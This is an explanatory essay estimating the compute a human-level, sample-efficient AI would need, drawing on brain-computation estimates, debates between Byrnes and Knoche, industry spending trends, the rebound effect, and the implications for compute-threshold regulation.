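The brain is the only known system that reaches human ability from a human amount of data, so its computation is the best available evidence of how much hardware a sample-efficient method would need. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

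Carlsmith's main method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Modelling what makes each of the 10¹¹ neurons fire gives the same range, at 100 to a million operations a second per neuron. Carlsmith thinks this range plausibly covers learning too, and that the brain's slower chemical signals would add little.

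Twenty years last about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, which gives these totals:

| Operations a second | Total over 20 years | Share of a 10²⁶ training run | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1/16,000 | 2.4 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1/160 | 240 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | about 3/5 | 24,000 years |

A run of 10²⁶ operations is close to current practice. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than that, and some much less. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. Anthropic's largest models may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, Fable 5.0. The research institute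 Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 800 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold a year.

By the central estimate, a person's brain does about as much computation in its first 20 years as was used to train Chinchilla. The person hears and reads about a 7,000th as many words, but the brain does about 7,500 times as much computation per word. Much of that computation goes into seeing and moving rather than learning language. Still, the amount of computation cannot explain why a 20-year-old can do so many things that Chinchilla could not.

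The estimate could be far too high or far too low. Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. An old estimate by Hans Moravec, which assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. A very detailed model of a single neuron could imply 10²¹, which over 20 years would be more than a thousand times the computation used to train Grok 4. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely (below 10%) that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. He finds the case for needing less than his main range more convincing than the case for needing more.

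He compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need fewer. He also warns that his figures are for running a system, and that training one is a further challenge. Multiplying those figures by 20 years accounts for part of the training, because the brain learns while it runs. But this assumes that somebody already has a learning program as good as the brain's, and it leaves out the evolution that produced the brain's program.

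### The case for a single graphics card

In 2025, Steven Byrnes guessed that human-level AI working at human speed would need about "one consumer gaming GPU", for training as well as for use. By human-level, he means an AI that could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks language models will never manage this and expects it to come from a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

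Byrnes takes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, starting from random connections. Human brains have changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people have since invented farming and space rockets. He infers that the algorithm must be general. It must also be simple enough for the genome to specify.

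In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on the brain's computation. He starts from Carlsmith's count of the brain's signals but puts it at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ a second, and he considers 10¹⁴ operations a second a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 nearly reaches that speed.

At human speed, the card would need over 20 years to gain 20 years of experience. Byrnes expects training to go at least 100 times faster than a human childhood, because a program can gather experience in many places at once and need not waste time as people do. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what language models took in 2022. His reference is GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would take at most about 2 × 10²². At the speed given above, one RTX 4090 would need almost eight years for that. Ten H100 cards, at about 10¹⁵ operations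 a second each, would need a little over three weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, so the single card indicates the scale of the hardware more than how he expects training to be done.

Spread over 20 years, 2 × 10²² operations come to about 3 × 10¹³ a second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes's figure is possible, but only if the brain does much less computation than Carlsmith's central estimate or a program could learn with less than the brain uses. Another commenter, who spent months on the question using different sources, also arrived at about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

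Readers with hardware experience objected that the card has too little memory and reads from it too slowly. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses take up 100 terabytes, more than 4,000 times the card's 24 gigabytes. The card also reaches full speed only when it uses each number it fetches from memory for many calculations. If every operation needs a new byte, 10¹⁴ operations a second require about 100 cards. Byrnes replied that counting synapses probably overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For instance, ten neighbouring synapses may act as a single connection, and a programmer could replace 100 neurons with one equivalent routine. Even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave 100 gigabytes, which is too much for one gaming card but fits on two H100s.

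Byrnes believes that the brain learns from much less data than neural networks do, but he says this is not the main reason for his low estimate. Even if the data gap turned out not to be real, his argument from the brain's computation would be unaffected.

### Does human-like learning cost more compute?

Samuel Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency, thinks most of what makes people quick learners costs computation:

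- Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on people's priors and innate rewards. A developer would have to design substitutes by hand or pay for a search or for extra training.
- World models, replay and artificial text all use extra computation in place of new data.
- The brain is very large. Its 150 trillion synapses are 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

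He also doubts that the brain has a better way of adjusting its connections. The brain almost certainly does not use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which passes errors backwards through the layers. But the alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed suit slow, noisy cells that communicate only with their neighbours. Many have to run the network several times before each adjustment, and on present evidence none matches backpropagation on graphics cards.

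Knoche concludes that training human-level AI would take at least 1,000 times more computing power than the best consumer card can supply. An RTX 4090 performs 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so 1,000 of them would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴. That is about a fortieth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and many companies and universities could afford that many cards. But he also makes the stronger claim that most ways of closing the gap would take more compute than today's frontier systems use.

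The stronger claim depends on how much data a brain-sized network would have to process. The table applies 6ND to a network with 150 trillion parameters, using estimates of human data from Patel and from Knoche's essay:

| Data | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A person's words up to 18 | 200 million | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Everything the senses take in (within Patel's range) | 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁵ |
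| Everything seen by age 12 (Knoche) | 600 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁹ |

The compute needed to train a network depends on how much data it processes as well as on its size. A brain-sized network that saw only the words a person does would need less compute than Chinchilla did, although by the Chinchilla formula it would learn far less from them than a person does. If it had to process all the visual data in Knoche's estimate, it would need about 1,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. The formula also assumes that every parameter is used for every token, while most of the brain's synapses are inactive at any given moment. A network that used a similarly small share of its parameters at a time would need much less compute.

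Knoche's list covers only known methods, and some possible causes of human efficiency would take little computing power. For instance, the potter who chose which temperature to test next hardly had to calculate anything. Choosing what to learn could in theory account for the whole gap, but *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* finds nothing very remarkable in what children actually choose.

In the comments on Knoche's essay, Byrnes argued that no known program could learn to drive as a teenager does. He anticipated and rejected two replies: that such a program would be too big for a car's computer, and that training it would cost too much. Knoche answered that size is a major obstacle and that some ideas are still missing, especially for learning continuously. He expects the missing ideas to need more compute "of some form", but adds that he may lack the imagination to see alternatives.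 Neither calculated how much compute the missing algorithm would need, so m remains as uncertain as before.

### What would settle the question?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. This supports Byrnes's belief that something important is missing, but not his estimate of the hardware, because a method that needs less data could need any amount of computation per token.

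Researchers could recognise a new curve by testing a method at several scales. The saving in data would grow with scale on a new curve, whereas a method that always reduces the data needed by the same factor, as Kim and colleagues expect of ensembles, only shifts the old one. If a new method raised the exponent for text in the Chinchilla formula from 0.28 to 0.41 without changing the other constants, 200 million tokens would achieve what now takes 1.4 trillion. A fairly small change in the exponent could therefore close most of the gap, which is why a result at a single scale is weak evidence.

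The strongest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a program that starts from random settings and learns many different skills on a few graphics cards, without copying human text. A theory of the cortex that researchers could turn into a useful program would also support it, as would evidence that very simple models of neurons capture everything that matters. His main premise would be wrong if a system built on a language model founded and ran a billion-dollar company by itself.

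If Knoche is right, machines will approach human sample efficiency step by step, through larger networks, world models and replay, while the compute per example keeps rising. He thinks EfficientZero V2 could probably learn to drive if it were greatly enlarged. The enlarged version would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current computer has. Its success at that size would support Knoche's view, while a small program that learned equally fast would support Byrnes's.

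The recent news from Anthropic partly supports both positions. McCandlish said that many of the latest gains came from better algorithms and not just from more compute, so the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. But he did not say that the models learned from less data. An algorithm can also save compute by using less of it on each token, which lowers m and leaves k at 1.

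Better data on this may become available. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, and OpenAI had already published its own. Outsiders could estimate k and m if the companies also published the number of tokens and the compute behind each point, but they usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

### The first system and later copies

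Estimates of training compute normally cover only the final run. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The search for a new learning algorithm could take far more computation than the final training run. The final run might take 6.3 × 10²³ operations, Carlsmith's central estimate for 20 years of brain activity. If developers needed 1,000 trials of that size to find the method, the search would take 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Grok 4's training. Anyone who knew the method could then train another system with a thousandth of that computation.

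Byrnes expects even the first system to need little computing power. He thinks researchers will find the algorithm by experimenting with toy models, and that getting from the first impressive results to AI well beyond human ability will take at most about 30 person-years of work. But he distinguishes the efficiency of the first systems from that of later ones, and someone could accept his estimate for later systems while expecting the first to barely reach human level on the world's largest clusters. The history of language models fits that expectation better, since large companies built capable models first and made them more efficient afterwards.

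Later systems would not cost much by the standards of the industry. One of Byrnes's readers put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025, falling to around $30,000 within five years. At those prices, the computation in the central estimate for a brain would cost about $420,000 in 2025 and $63,000 after the fall. Even at 10¹⁷ operations a second, the cost would be $42 million in 2025, a small fraction of OpenAI's annual spending.

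Copying a finished system takes no training, and imitating one takes less than inventing it. Patel cites a finding by Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He attributes this to distillation, since competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface but not its developers' training tricks. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Knoche doubts that anyone could train human-level AI on a consumer graphics card, but thinks a finished system might well run on one.

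The difference matters for governments that want to oversee AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because they might detect the first system but miss later ones. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could eventually train their own systems, which would make monitoring only slightly useful, while Knoche expects monitoring to stay relevant. backslashN calls the news about Claude's training compute bad for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov is less worried, reasoning that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take 10²⁶ operations.

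McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. A program that learned with as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain would use a sixteenth of that lower threshold.

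## Would better sample efficiency lower the total demand for compute?

The industry's total use of compute could still rise even if each system took less to train. In recent years the cost of any given capability has fallen very quickly, while total spending on computing has kept rising.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only about fivefold a year two years later.

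Better algorithms explain only part of this fall in prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. They attribute about threefold a year to algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Neither study measures sample efficiency. Prices can fall even while models need more data, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run.

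Spending has risen. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total, though not all of it goes to AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the same quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, slower than the four- to fivefold yearly growth in compute for frontier training runs.

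### The rebound effect

A tenfold fall in price lowers total spending only if use grows less than tenfold. Suppose a company pays 10 cents each for a million questions, or $100,000, and the price then falls to 1 cent. If the company now asks three million questions, its bill drops to $30,000. At ten million the bill is back to $100,000, and at 50 million it is $500,000.

Economists call this the rebound effect. People respond to a saving by using more, which cancels some or all of the saving. William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

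In AI, use has grown faster than prices have fallen. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimate that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion to $30 billion during 2025. If the price of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold in that time, customers' spending at the end of the year could buy about 60 times as much at that level as it could at the start. But customers mostly moved to better models that reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* shows the effect on benchmarks, where the cost of running new models stayed flat or rose while the price of any fixed score fell sharply.

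These figures don't prove that lower prices caused the higher spending, because the models also learned to do new kinds of work, such as long programming tasks. Better sample efficiency would probably both make existing skills cheaper to teach and make AI useful in fields where examples are scarce.

### More developers and more capable leaders

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes two effects of needing less data. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets better results from the data it already has. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the same reasoning to money spent on training compute.

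Suppose three developers have training budgets of $1 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and a certain capability costs $1 billion to train. Only the largest developer can afford it. If efficiency improves tenfold, the cost drops to $100 million and the second developer can afford it too. The largest can then train a system that would have cost $10 billion before. After two more tenfold improvements, the smallest can afford the original capability. If all three keep spending their full budgets, total spending on training does not fall.

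The size of each effect depends on how a method saves data. Tucker and colleagues distinguish methods that work like adding a fixed amount of data from those that work like multiplying it. If pretraining helps as much as 1,000 extra scans, a hospital with 40 scans effectively has 26 times as many, while a company with a million gains only 0.1%. A method that makes each scan as useful as ten helps both in the same proportion. Even then, the large company may earn more from it because, as Tucker and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a firm with more users.

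Pilz and colleagues add that the largest developers have also raised their budgets faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. Both trends widen their lead. Smaller developers can catch up when a task has a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little.

### What would make demand level off?

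Ceilings like this could cause demand for compute to saturate. If AI became good enough for most of the tasks people will pay for, further efficiency gains would just lower costs. You and Bye describe another possibility, in which most potential customers have adopted AI and new models no longer open up new uses. They calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the present size of the world economy in about six years. Growth must slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

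People's time could also limit the demand for compute. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the cost of finished work includes failed attempts, checks and a person's approval, and expected this cost to fall much more slowly than the price of achieving a benchmark score. If a lawyer can review only ten contracts a day, cheaper drafts will not create demand for a thousand a day.

In 2026 AI chips were scarce and rents for them rose, whereas saturated demand would have left chips idle and lowered rents. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes how companies rationed computing power. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up capacity, and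 Anthropic metered tokens during peak hours.

Growth in compute could also stop because money runs out while demand is still unmet. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and doubts that the fastest growth can continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If money did run out, better sample efficiency would let companies do more with the chips they have, and they would probably still use all of them.

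### Which uses of compute would shrink?

A gain in sample efficiency affects some uses of compute much more than others:

| Use | Likely effect of needing less data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Less compute, unless the work per token rises as much as the number of tokens falls |
| Reinforcement learning | Less compute if the model needs fewer attempts at each task |
| Generating data | Less compute, unless the method itself relies on artificial data |
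| Experiments | Less compute per trial, but researchers may run more trials |
| Serving users | No direct saving, and more compute if the method needs a larger model |

Companies' accounts combine the first four as research and development. Using press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users. Research and development therefore took about 60% of its compute spending. The share was 79% at the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at its rival Z.ai in the first half of that year.

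If a new method had cut Anthropic's spending on research and development compute to a tenth, its total compute spending would have fallen by only 54%, from $6.8 billion to about $3.1 billion, because serving users would have cost as much as before. Growth in use could then have returned the total to $6.8 billion once spending on serving users had grown 2.4-fold. That would take less than eight months if this spending grew at the same rate as Anthropic's total compute spending, which is fourfold a year.

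Patel's argument about sessions explains why companies can tolerate wasteful training. If Anthropic had spread the $4.1 billion over 10 billion sessions, training would have added 41 cents to the cost of each session. Over 100 billion sessions, it would have added about 4 cents. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he compares a model to a person who has to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training such a person would make no sense because they could work on only one project at a time, whereas a trained model can work on any number at once.

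This calculation changes if a model has to learn separately for each customer, such as a law firm with its own unwritten standards. Each round of training then serves only one customer, so sample efficiency matters much more. Learning on the job could also increase the compute used per token. A model that learned from everything it read while working would need about three times as many operations as one that only answered, because it would also train on each token.

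The leading developers' language models are also only part of the market for compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to other language models, video, biology, robotics and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Social media companies have plenty of data on what people click, so a method that needs fewer examples might save them little compute. In robotics, where data are scarce, such a method could create demand that hardly exists today.

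### Gains that depend on scale

How much smaller developers benefit from more efficient methods depends on whether those methods work as well on small budgets as on large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. It treated changes in how the savings grow with scale as negligible.

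In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times as efficient. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100 times.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, it comes to 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and text adds a factor of 3.7, and all other improvements add 2.6:

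352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this gain when it is measured logarithmically, so that every doubling counts equally. A developer with a small budget would have gained far less. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The earlier estimate is 6.5 times as large as the total found here. Better training data, which the researchers did not test, could account for part of the difference.

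*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequences with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A developer with A = 10 and T = 10 has a capability of 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because T is still 10. The developer has to buy more compute to benefit from the better algorithms. But the paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that need less of it.

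A sample-efficient method could fall into either group. Built-in knowledge is often most useful when data are scarce, so it would help small developers. A method with a better scaling exponent would save more as training runs grew, which would give the largest companies a reason to buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a method might look unimpressive in small tests, so a laboratory with little compute could overlook it.

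### Bets on data efficiency

Some start-ups, including Flapping Airplanes and Q Labs, have made data efficiency their main goal. Q Labs runs a contest, Slowrun, that lets entrants use extra computation on the same text, so it does not treat data efficiency as a way to save compute. If this approach succeeds, companies short of data will need more compute.

The large AI companies mostly buy more data instead. Patel thinks this works for common office tasks. For other tasks, he says, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency.

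Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this plan could work. It distinguishes between having too few examples of a familiar kind, having examples of too low a quality, and having no examples of some skill. It argues that AI systems improving their own software inside a data centre could develop a learning method as efficient as a person's. They would then need only as many examples of each job as a person does, and companies could gather those within months. A learning method found on artificial tasks should also work on real ones, just as the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go.

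Forethought expects two delays. AI systems learn today's methods from millions of articles and programs written by people, but no such material will exist for the methods they invent. And once their work surpasses that of the best experts, they can no longer improve by copying experts and must spend compute on producing better examples themselves. Forethought thinks each delay would slow every step, but later steps could still be faster than earlier ones. It takes more seriously the possibility that progress in algorithms depends on increasing training compute. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held fixed, the acceleration might never start.

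Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects that no learning method can help when the relevant data do not exist, even one that makes each example worth 1,000. He argues that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code online is itself the work.

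Reed thinks simulation is not enough either, because the data centre has no reliable way to check the results. He cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the programming benchmark solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information, such as which product customers will prefer, does not exist until somebody offers them a choice.

Forethought and Reed agree that AI systems need experience of real work, but disagree about how long they would take to get it. Forethought's estimate of months is plausible for tasks that give quick feedback, but much less plausible for running a company or testing a drug, where one result can take years. Better sample efficiency would reduce the number of results needed, but not the wait for each. If Reed is right, companies will have to deploy models widely to collect this experience, so some of the compute saved in training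 will be used to serve users.

### Rules based on training compute

Governments use training compute as a rough sign of which models could be dangerous, since developers can estimate it before training begins. Better sample efficiency would make it a less reliable sign. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model similar to one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A method that let models learn as much from one token as they now learn from 100, with no extra compute per token, would reduce the requirement to 10²⁴ at once.

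Regulators can lower a threshold to keep up with gradual progress, but each reduction covers more developers, many of them with harmless models. A sudden improvement might leave regulators no time to react. Some dangerous models may never come near the threshold. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10²⁰ operations to train, and note that similar biological tools could help people develop weapons. If a developer releases a model's parameters, somebody else could also add a dangerous skill with a few examples and very little compute. This would become easier if models learned from less data.

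The case for thresholds rests on the performance effect. When efficiency improves, developers with the most compute can also build more capable models, so they are likely to discover most new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues therefore argue that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Governments could require them to test their models and share what they find, then use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, others will take longer to catch up.

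The argument is weaker where attack is easier than defence. A small group able to design a dangerous virus would be a threat even if large companies had much better models, because a better model may not find a cure. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments watch for the capability itself and prepare ways to restrict its spread.
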